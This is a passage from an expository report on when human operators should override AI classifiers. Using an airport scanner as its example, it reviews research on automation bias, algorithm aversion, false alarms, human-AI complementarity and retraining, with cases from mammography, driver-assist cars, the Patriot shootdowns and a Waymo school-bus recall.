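The doctors nevertheless looked worse than the score by ordinary measures. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right in retrospect. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of those who needed hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%. An airport that compared only the overall accuracy of its officers and software could therefore miss useful information that the officers have.

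An officer at a screen may have such information even though the software receives the same image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested this kind of case with chest X-rays. No two X-rays are identical, so they looked for a group of images that a set of algorithms could not tell apart. Across 500 X-rays, eight leading models from a public competition all diagnosed a collapsed lung in 148 patients. Three radiologists who saw only the X-rays could partly separate the patients in this group who had the condition from those who didn't.

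It is less clear whether overriding would have helped. The reported percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The table shows what would have happened if each radiologist's answer had replaced the models' diagnosis.

| | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
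| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

The paper's measure is a correlation, which is zero for any model that gives all the patients the same diagnosis, so all three radiologists score higher than the models. But if a missed collapse is worse than a false alarm, letting any of the radiologists overrule the models would have done harm. It would be better to treat a radiologist's doubt as a reason to examine the patient again, which corresponds to declaring the object unknown.

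The meaning of such a test also depends on which algorithms it includes. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) considers every model that could feasibly be computed. An expert who beats all of them must have information from outside the training data. Beating eight models is much weaker evidence of this, because a newer model might find what the radiologists saw in the X-rays.

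The test has also been useful where experts act on their judgement as well as making predictions. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) applied a version of it to advisers at Georgia State University, who met students and received alerts from software that predicted academic risk. The researchers estimated that in about two thirds of interventions, the advisers plausibly used facts unavailable to an algorithm to target the right students. The advisers' notes mention such facts, including money problems and personal circumstances. The researchers stress that passing the test is necessary for this kind of expertise but doesn't prove it, because records alone can't show what would have happened without the intervention. An officer's records have a similar gap if nobody finds out what was in the bags that passed.

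### How well people use their discretion

Extra information does not guarantee good overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges often overrode its recommendations.

To measure skill separately from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how many would have misbehaved had the algorithm chosen which 80% to release. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so they estimated it from differences between judges, to whom the court assigned cases more or less at random.

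On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, sees suggestive evidence that the skilled judges are better at picking out the relevant parts of that information, though it notes that the sample contained only 62 judges. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people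 after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The airport equivalent would be an officer who starts opening harmless bags after hearing about a bomb elsewhere.

Other field studies reviewed by Angelova and colleagues are mixed but mostly unfavourable to overriding. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, possibly because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

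These studies are strong evidence against unrestricted overrides on familiar cases. They are weaker evidence about novel objects, because the bail algorithm made predictions about the kind of people it was designed for. Still, nobody has shown that people use discretion better on unfamiliar cases. If an officer's suspicions are no better than random, they have a likelihood ratio of 1. In the scanner example, a novel object labelled "harmless" then still has a 0.7% chance of being a threat, and the officer should accept the label.

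### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

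| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people outperformed the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI outperformed people | −0.54 |

AI assistance usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The loss was somewhat larger, at −0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

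In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with one study that used the same design for several tasks. In sorting bird photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%.

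If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the person, the AI or both would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People came close to choosing the right answer whenever either had it on the birds, but on the reviews they often overrode correct AI answers with wrong ones of their own.

Results varied widely around these averages, and most of the variation remains unexplained. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that the studies may not represent real workplaces. The analysis did not separate familiar from novel cases. It would support overriding the machine on novel objects if people outperform it there, but an officer sees both kinds in one queue. An officer who is better than the machine on the few novel objects but worse on the many familiar ones could lower overall accuracy by treating both kinds alike.

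*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) examines whether people and AI make different mistakes. It separates the opportunity, cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, from the risk, cases where the AI is right and the person is wrong. The paper recommends measuring people's accuracy separately on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, since assistance can change both. It measures shared errors by their covariance, which is positive when people and AI fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

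For novel objects, an airport would have to calculate this covariance from verdicts about danger rather than from labels. The machine mislabels every novel object, so the covariance of labelling errors is always zero, no matter how often the officer and the software are both wrong about the danger.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that people who don't know how good the AI's information is compared with their own can still adopt a strategy that is guaranteed to improve the expected result. This requires the AI's errors to be negatively correlated with the person's, so that each tends to be right where the other is wrong. Such a strategy would suit an officer faced with a novel object, who cannot know the machine's accuracy. But the officer would first need evidence that the errors are negatively correlated on such objects, and a bomb in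 a hair dryer's shell would tend to fool both the officer and the machine.

### Conditions an operator could apply

An officer at a conveyor belt has no time to multiply likelihood ratios. The rule can still be turned into a few conditions for holding a bag that the machine would pass:

1. The safe default costs much less than the mistake it might prevent.
2. Something besides the flag suggests that the object is new to the classifier. For example, the most similar training images look nothing like it. The officer's own surprise is not enough.
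3. The officer can name a specific observation, such as a wire that runs from the battery into a sealed block. "It looks odd" does not count.
4. That observation is more common in threats than in harmless new products.

The fourth condition has to be much stricter for a familiar object. In the invented example, the observation would have to be more than 19 times as common in threats as in harmless objects, compared with 1.4 times for a novel object.

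Dismissing an alarm calls for more care, because a mistake lets a threat through. The officer should have evidence that the machine did not use, such as a swab result or a look at the opened device. Looking again at the barrel that set off the alarm is a poor substitute, because the barrel may mislead the officer in the same way. Without such evidence, the officer should declare the object unknown and keep the bag.

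## Accepting wrong labels and rejecting right ones

Operators depart from the override rule when they rely on the classifier too much (over-reliance) or too little (under-reliance). Whether a decision counts as either depends on what the operator could have known at the time, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad.

Suppose an officer passes a bag labelled "hair dryer" and the hair dryer contains a bomb. If the scan showed a wire running from the battery into a sealed block, the officer over-relied on the label. If the scan looked like that of any other hair dryer, the officer made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Luck can also make guesses look like good judgment, since an officer who opens bags at random will occasionally find a knife that the machine missed.

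The information available to the officer has to include whatever they could easily have obtained, such as another view of the bag. Otherwise, an officer who never looked at the screen would not count as over-relying on the machine.

### Why an agreement rate is not enough

The easiest thing to record is how often an operator agrees with the machine, but this figure mixes good decisions with bad ones:

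agreement = a × R + (1 − a) × W

Here a is the machine's accuracy, and R and W are the shares of right and wrong labels, respectively, that the operator accepts. Suppose a machine gives only two verdicts, "harmless" and "threat", and is right 80% of the time. Two officers can agree with it equally often and still get very different results.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 100% | 85% |
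| Wrong verdicts accepted | 20% | 80% |
| Agreement with the machine | 84% | 84% |
| Correct decisions | 96% | 72% |

Officer A corrects most of the classifier's errors. Officer B accepts most of them and rejects some of its correct labels, and so does worse than the classifier would alone.

Experimenters therefore need to know when the machine is wrong, and to count those cases separately from the ones where it is right. Even then, the share of wrong labels that people accept overstates over-reliance, because some people would have made the same mistake without the machine. Experimenters can address this by comparing them with people who work unaided, or by asking for an answer before and after showing the label. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one suggests over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer after seeing the right label suggests under-reliance. However, people who have already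 committed to an answer may be harder to influence than an officer who sees the label from the start.

Unaided accuracy also roughly indicates how much information the image contains. If most people can identify an object from the image alone, the image contains enough evidence to reject a wrong label.

### Four habits behind the errors

Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Complacency means checking less because the machine has worked well so far. An officer who studies every scan is not complacent, but still shows automation bias if they give too much weight to the label.

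Two other habits lead to under-reliance. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. Distrust caused by false alarms, often called the cry-wolf effect, makes people ignore alarms or respond to them slowly. An officer who is averse to the scanner would doubt both its alarms and its "harmless" verdicts, whereas one who has heard too many false alarms may still trust the scanner when it raises no alarm.

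These habits are not always mistakes. Ignoring an alarm is sensible if checking it is likely to prevent too little harm to justify the time and effort. Much of the evidence about these habits is old. *Trusted Partners*, a review by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most studies of trust in machines were about automated systems or traditional expert systems, with notably fewer on AI.

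### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

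| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect sizes (r) were between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more worrying than it was.

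The researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted, so the table can't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly on their own. The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers is an upper estimate of the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes any benefit from right ones.

The same figures give some evidence that radiologists rejected right answers. If the figures describe the 40 test mammograms, inexperienced radiologists rejected about one correct suggestion in five. They lost an average of 5.7 correct ratings this way and gained only 2.4 by rejecting wrong suggestions, so they would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists lost about 5.0 correct ratings and gained 5.5, so they did slightly better than the suggestions alone. Some of the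 rejections may have been minor, because neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a more recent experiment by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had marked as suspicious.

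For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. The images therefore contained enough evidence for most readers to find most of these cancers unaided. Eye tracking showed that readers paid slightly less attention to these cancers when they used the tool. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes fit complacency, but they seem too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Readers probably also gave less weight to what they saw.

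Of the healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 21% when working alone and 39% with the tool, so they didn't simply copy it. In one example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region when working alone, but only two did so with the tool, which displayed scores of 10% and 35%. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. But all readers did the two rounds in the same order, so some of the change could have come from practice or the passage of time.

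The missed cancers are the more worrying result for an officer, because a scanner that raises no alarm about a novel weapon gives the same kind of false reassurance.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle

A driver who supervises a self-steering car accepts its behaviour by doing nothing. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each supervised a car that followed another for 30 minutes, usually at 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal either a stationary car made of balloon material or a filled rubbish bag. The driver had about three seconds before reaching it, and could also have glimpsed it from a curve 14 seconds before.

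In the first experiment, the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Only 6 of the 30 drivers steered away. During the drive, 11 had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Sixteen drivers neither acted nor felt an impulse to, and their most common explanation was that they trusted the car.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver. The researchers added messages that told drivers to watch the road, and some drivers also got reminders to hold the wheel. Before the third experiment, drivers took a 30-minute class or equivalent training. It covered the car's failure to detect objects on the road and the need to brake or steer around them.

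| Experiment | Obstacle | Reminders | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rubbish bag | Watch the road | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Rubbish bag | Watch the road | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Rubbish bag | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Stationary car | Watch the road | 3 of 15 |
| 3 | Stationary car | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 5 of 15 |

Overall, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The reminders made people look at the road much more, but holding the wheel did not reduce crashes. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. One driver who crashed explained that the car had made no errors up to that point.

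Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. In the third experiment, 87% of drivers realised at some point that they needed to act, though most of those who crashed said they realised it too late. Inattention may still explain some crashes. In the last five seconds of that experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away from the road, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash.

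The drivers had been told about the car's limitations, so most of these crashes look like over-reliance when judged by the information they had. However, the track may have made people more passive than they would be in traffic. A safety driver was on board, and some participants in the second experiment said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do.

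*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, similarly found that drivers responded later to hazards, and came closer to hitting them, when they supervised a car that steered itself than when they drove manually.

### Reasoning puzzles and a 30-second limit

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They regard it as broader than automation bias because people who surrender stop reasoning about the problem altogether. They tested it with seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

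Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and a confident explanation of the tempting wrong answer to the others. The first experiment had 359 participants, including 121 who had no chatbot.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

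People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They also ended up about 12 percentage points more confident, on average, than people without a chatbot.

The 80% figure overstates over-reliance, because most people got these puzzles wrong without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't consult it, every 100 of these consultations led to about 27 fewer correct answers. This is still a large effect, especially since anyone can check an answer of 10 cents by adding up the prices.

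The second experiment tested a time limit. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. Without the chatbot, the limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. It did not make people consult the chatbot more often, and they followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72% with the limit and 75% without). They followed a smaller share of its right answers (67% with the limit and 80% without), perhaps because some ran out of time.

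The time limit mainly affected whether people who rejected a wrong answer went on to find the right one. In Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, people under the time limit rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one in only 6% of the cases where the chatbot was wrong, about 12 points less than without the limit. In another 14%, they rejected the wrong answer but still failed to solve the puzzle. A statistical model suggested that the limit also raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than correcting it, though the estimate was very uncertain (odds ratio 3.2, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). An airport that monitored only how often its officers overrode the machine could therefore miss the harm done by a deadline, because the number of overrides might stay the same while fewer of them were right.

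In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When this group consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. The payments and feedback therefore made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the chatbot. But they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles for which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they attempted without it.

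These experiments used reasoning puzzles, in which people can work out the right answer. An officer may be unable to tell from a scan what a gadget is, so the exact rates may not apply.

### Friend or enemy

Soldiers who have to tell friends from enemies can use an aid that sends a signal to the target. A friendly target with a working transponder answers, and the aid identifies it as a friend. If it gets no answer, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

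How a soldier should respond to the label "unknown" depends on what share of unknown targets are enemies. Suppose every target is either an enemy or a friend, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. If 80% of unknown targets are enemies, the soldier should hold fire only on evidence that is more than 4 times as likely to appear if the target is a friend as if it is an enemy. If 60% are enemies, more than 1.5 times as likely is enough. Shooting a friend is usually the worse mistake, so the soldier should often hold fire on weaker evidence than this.

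Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested 24 people in a simulation of this task, with and without the aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by the change in response bias, a person's general readiness to give one answer instead of the other. People who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately. Across participants, trust in the aid was related to reliance on it, but beliefs about its reliability were not.

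During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, wrong labels from the Patriot, an American air-defence system, led its operators to shoot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for this label were very broad because they covered many missiles used around the world. The jet's transponder did not respond. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired.

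The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have changed the label as the jet's flight path changed.

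On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a 2005 review of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the system's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. The board also reported that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook one in 4,000 of those flights for a missile would have produced about ten false missiles, roughly as many as the real ones.

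The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, with a wrong label from the system and no signal from the aircraft's transponder, so it is hard to blame them for relying on the label too much. The people who planned their training and set the classification criteria had more time, and could have foreseen that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber enemy missiles.

### Rejecting labels that are right

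Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five experiments, participants saw forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's next forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

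Shaw and Nave cite work by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people often preferred algorithmic judgement to human judgement on structured tasks. In Shaw and Nave's own experiments, most people chose to use the chatbot. People may trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust once they see its mistakes. An officer who opens a bag after each alarm sees every false alarm, but may never learn about the threats that the officer missed and the machine would have caught.

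Radiologists can also give an AI too little weight without having watched it fail. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve their assessments, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Compared with an ideal reader who combined both sources by Bayes' rule, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both drew on the same image.

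The second mistake, the correlation neglect described earlier, can cause over-reliance. The same person can therefore undervalue an AI's predictions in general and still be too confident when the AI agrees with their own judgment.

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested professional baggage screeners with software that detected explosives. In one arrangement, the software marked suspicious areas and the screener decided whether the alarm was justified. In another, the software's alarm was final. Letting the software decide improved overall detection but slightly increased false alarms. This suggests that screeners dismissed some correct alarms when they had the final decision. The software helped inexperienced screeners more. Experienced screeners already detected bombs well and benefited only when the explosive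 had no detonator or wiring attached.

### How people respond to false alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, interrupted 138 students with occasional alarms while they worked on a task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, while the rest responded to nearly all or nearly none of the alarms.

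Matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and an officer checks 25 at random, the officer will find about 6 of the 25 threats. Checking every alarm is better if missing a threat is more than four times as bad as checking an alarm. At a real checkpoint, the share of true alarms may be below 1%, and an officer who matched that share would check almost none of the alarms. That would be severe under-reliance, because a missed bomb is far more than a hundred times as bad as a bag search.

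False alarms don't always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 real-world warnings that aircraft were too close together, about 45% of which were false. At control centres with more false warnings, controllers ignored more of them, but there was no sign that they ignored true warnings or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. Controllers can check a warning by watching the aircraft, but an officer looking at a sealed block inside a gadget may have no such independent evidence.

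One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described a stronger reaction. The driver recalled that a car had braked on a clear motorway, dropping from 80 to about 40 miles per hour almost at once. After that, the driver stopped using the automation for about a month. A single interview can't establish how common this is, but it shows that one startling false detection can make a person stop using the whole system, including the parts that work.

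### When following the machine is rational

One objection to much of this research is that people should follow a machine that is usually right. If an operator and a machine disagree about which of two verdicts is correct, and their errors are independent, then

p(machine right, given disagreement) = a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

where a is the machine's accuracy and h is the operator's. If the machine is right 95% of the time and the operator 80%, the machine is right in 83% of their disagreements. When both mistakes are equally bad, the operator should normally give way. An operator who always did so would accept every wrong verdict, and an experimenter who counted only accepted errors would report the worst possible automation bias. By the definition used here, there might be no over-reliance at all.

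The objection applies to some of the mammography results. The suggestions that Dratsch and colleagues used were right only 70% of the time in the main test, so a reader who was 80% accurate would be right in about 63% of disagreements if there were only two categories. But the radiologists had no reason to expect such low accuracy, since the first ten suggestions were correct. Someone who started with no idea of the AI's accuracy and judged all ten to be correct could reasonably estimate it at 11/12, or 92%. With that estimate, the same 80% accurate reader should expect the AI to be right in 73% of disagreements.

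The chatbot experiments also support the objection up to a point. When the chatbot was right on half of the puzzles, people with access to it solved about 51% on average, compared with 46% for people without it. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender isn't inherently irrational and may be the best policy when the machine is statistically superior.

However, an operator with an average accuracy of 80% may be 99% sure about a particular object. If that confidence is justified, the machine in the first example has only a 16% chance of being right, and the operator should override it. A rational operator would therefore accept fewer wrong labels when the evidence against them was stronger. The radiologists who missed cancers they had found six weeks earlier don't fit this pattern well, and neither do the drivers who knew their car couldn't detect objects on the road.

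The mix of objects in the machine's record also matters. In the earlier checkpoint example, only 1.9% of flagged objects were novel at the lower threshold. If the machine labels 95% of the familiar ones correctly, an officer who accepts every label will be right about 93% of the time and will see good reason to continue, but will accept a wrong label for every novel object.

### How much of this evidence concerns novel objects

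Most of these results come from familiar objects or from tasks without any objects.

| Evidence | What people judged | Was it new to the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms | No; the AI was a pretence and the researchers chose its suggestions |
| Yan Chen's team | Mammograms | No; the tool missed examples of the disease it was designed to detect |
| Victor and colleagues | A rubbish bag or a stationary car | The bag was of a kind that drivers had learned the car would not detect |
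| Wang and colleagues | Simulated soldiers | No; the aid checks for a transponder, whatever the target looks like |
| Patriot shootdowns | Military jets | No; the system gave familiar types of aircraft the wrong label |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Chest X-rays | No |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | There were no objects to classify |

The rubbish bag test is the closest match, but only from the driver's point of view. It shows how people behave when a machine that has worked perfectly for half an hour fails without warning to deal with an object. The researchers had arranged for the car not to respond, so the test can't be used to judge how a classifier would have labelled the bag.

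Nobody seems to have measured how often people accept a real classifier's label for an object outside its known classes after a long run of correct labels. Strange objects might make people more careful, because the label looks less plausible. Or people might defer more, because they are unsure what the object is and already have a label for it. In the third Volvo experiment, 8 of 30 drivers hit the bag and 8 of 30 hit the stationary car, so there is no sign that either object made people more careful than the other. With such small groups, though, the results are also compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

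## Checking in real time or retraining offline

An officer who opens a flagged bag and finds a massager has resolved only that one flag. The next passenger who packs the same model sets off the same flag, and an officer has to open that bag too. The airport can keep checking these bags by hand, or engineers can retrain the classifier to recognise the massager as a known class.

In offline retraining, annotators label stored cases, and engineers use the labelled cases to update the classifier, test it and release a new version. No one is waiting to act on the label, so an annotator can spend an hour on one picture or ask a specialist. An operator checking a bag in real time has to work faster but can open it or question the passenger.

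| | Operator checks each object | Engineers retrain offline |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds or minutes | Usually weeks or months |
| Cost per case | About the same every time | High for each release, then close to zero |
| Recurrence | Best for objects that rarely return | Best for objects that keep returning |
| Harm while waiting | A bag or a car stands still | Every object that arrives before the release still needs handling |
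| Risk to what already works | A wrong answer affects one object | A fault affects every machine with the new version |

### When retraining pays for itself

Suppose the gadget turns up 40 times a day, each review costs $2, and retraining and testing cost $10,000. Then

break-even time = 10,000 / (40 × 2) = 125 days

The 125 days to break even start on the day of the release, because officers keep reviewing the gadget until then. If people stop buying it after three months, the airport loses money. A gadget that turns up once a day would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to break even. But one release can add several classes, and ten gadgets that each turn up four times a day also break even after 125 days if they share the same $10,000 cost.

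The simple version assumes that the new classifier handles every gadget and breaks nothing, and that officers never make mistakes. Without those assumptions,

daily saving = n × f × (c + h) − b

Here n is the number of recurrences, f is the share that the new version handles correctly without review, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm per gadget from the officer's mistakes, and b is the daily cost of errors that the new version introduces.

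If the new version handles 80% of the gadgets, the saving falls from $80 to $64 a day and the break-even time rises to 156 days. If it also mislabels ten familiar objects a day that the old version got right, at $2 each, the saving falls to $44 a day and the break-even time rises to 227 days. If officers also misjudge 1% of the gadgets and each mistake costs $500, h is $5, the saving rises to $204 a day, and the break-even time falls to 49 days.

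In this last case, waiting for the release also costs more than the retraining. If the release takes 60 days to prepare, 2,400 gadgets arrive in the meantime and officers misjudge about 24 of them, at a cost of $12,000.

### From stored cases to a new release

Gravity Spy is a project in which volunteers help to sort noise from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. The detectors pick up short bursts of noise, called glitches, that can hide or imitate a signal from space. Software turns each glitch into a picture of its frequencies over time, and a classifier assigns the picture to a known class. New kinds of glitch appear as the detectors and their surroundings change, so the project has to keep extending its list. The steps are similar at a checkpoint:

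1. **Store.** The system keeps each picture with the classifier's label and confidence. A checkpoint should also keep the officer's answer and a record of what was in the bag. Because novelty scores miss some objects, it should store a random sample of unflagged bags as well.
2. **Label.** Several volunteers look at the same picture and choose a known class or "None of the Above".
3. **Group.** Volunteers who notice a recurring shape collect examples and propose a new class. Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying the unknown*, added a search tool that starts from one glitch and finds others with similar features, since rare types are hard to collect by chance.
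4. **Retrain.** Engineers train on old and new examples together. A network trained only on the new ones tends to lose its accuracy on the old classes, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.
5. **Test.** They measure accuracy separately for each class, on pictures that played no part in training.
6. **Release.** The new version replaces the old one, ideally on a few machines first.

Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data*, updated the classifier after new glitches appeared in LIGO's third observing run. The new version assigned 27% of all glitches at the detector in Livingston, Louisiana, to a class that the previous version lacked. This was the most common kind of noise there.

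Waiting did limited harm in this case because scientists could relabel the old recordings after the update, but an airport can't inspect a bag again after its flight has left.

### What retraining can break

A rise in overall accuracy can hide new errors. Suppose a classifier labels 95,000 of 100,000 test images correctly and a new version labels 96,000 correctly. The new version may have fixed 1,000 errors and added none, or fixed 3,000 and added 2,000. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the added errors negative flips. They reduce these flips by training the new version to stay close to the old one on images that the old one got right.

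New errors are especially difficult for operators because they have learned where the old version fails. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the people who use it less accurate. If a new version of a scanner starts mislabelling laptops, an officer who has never seen it make that mistake has little reason to look closely at them.

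Software releases can also cause faults when two features interact. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes such a case in the company's driverless taxis. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The older features had not caused this before the release.

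### The Austin school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. The first known failure from the new release came on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past its extended stop arm. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Even this expedited fix took 56 days from the first known failure. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

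The recall report does not mention a return to the earlier version during those weeks. Going back is often the quickest way to fix a fault introduced by a new release, although it would also have removed any improvements in that release.

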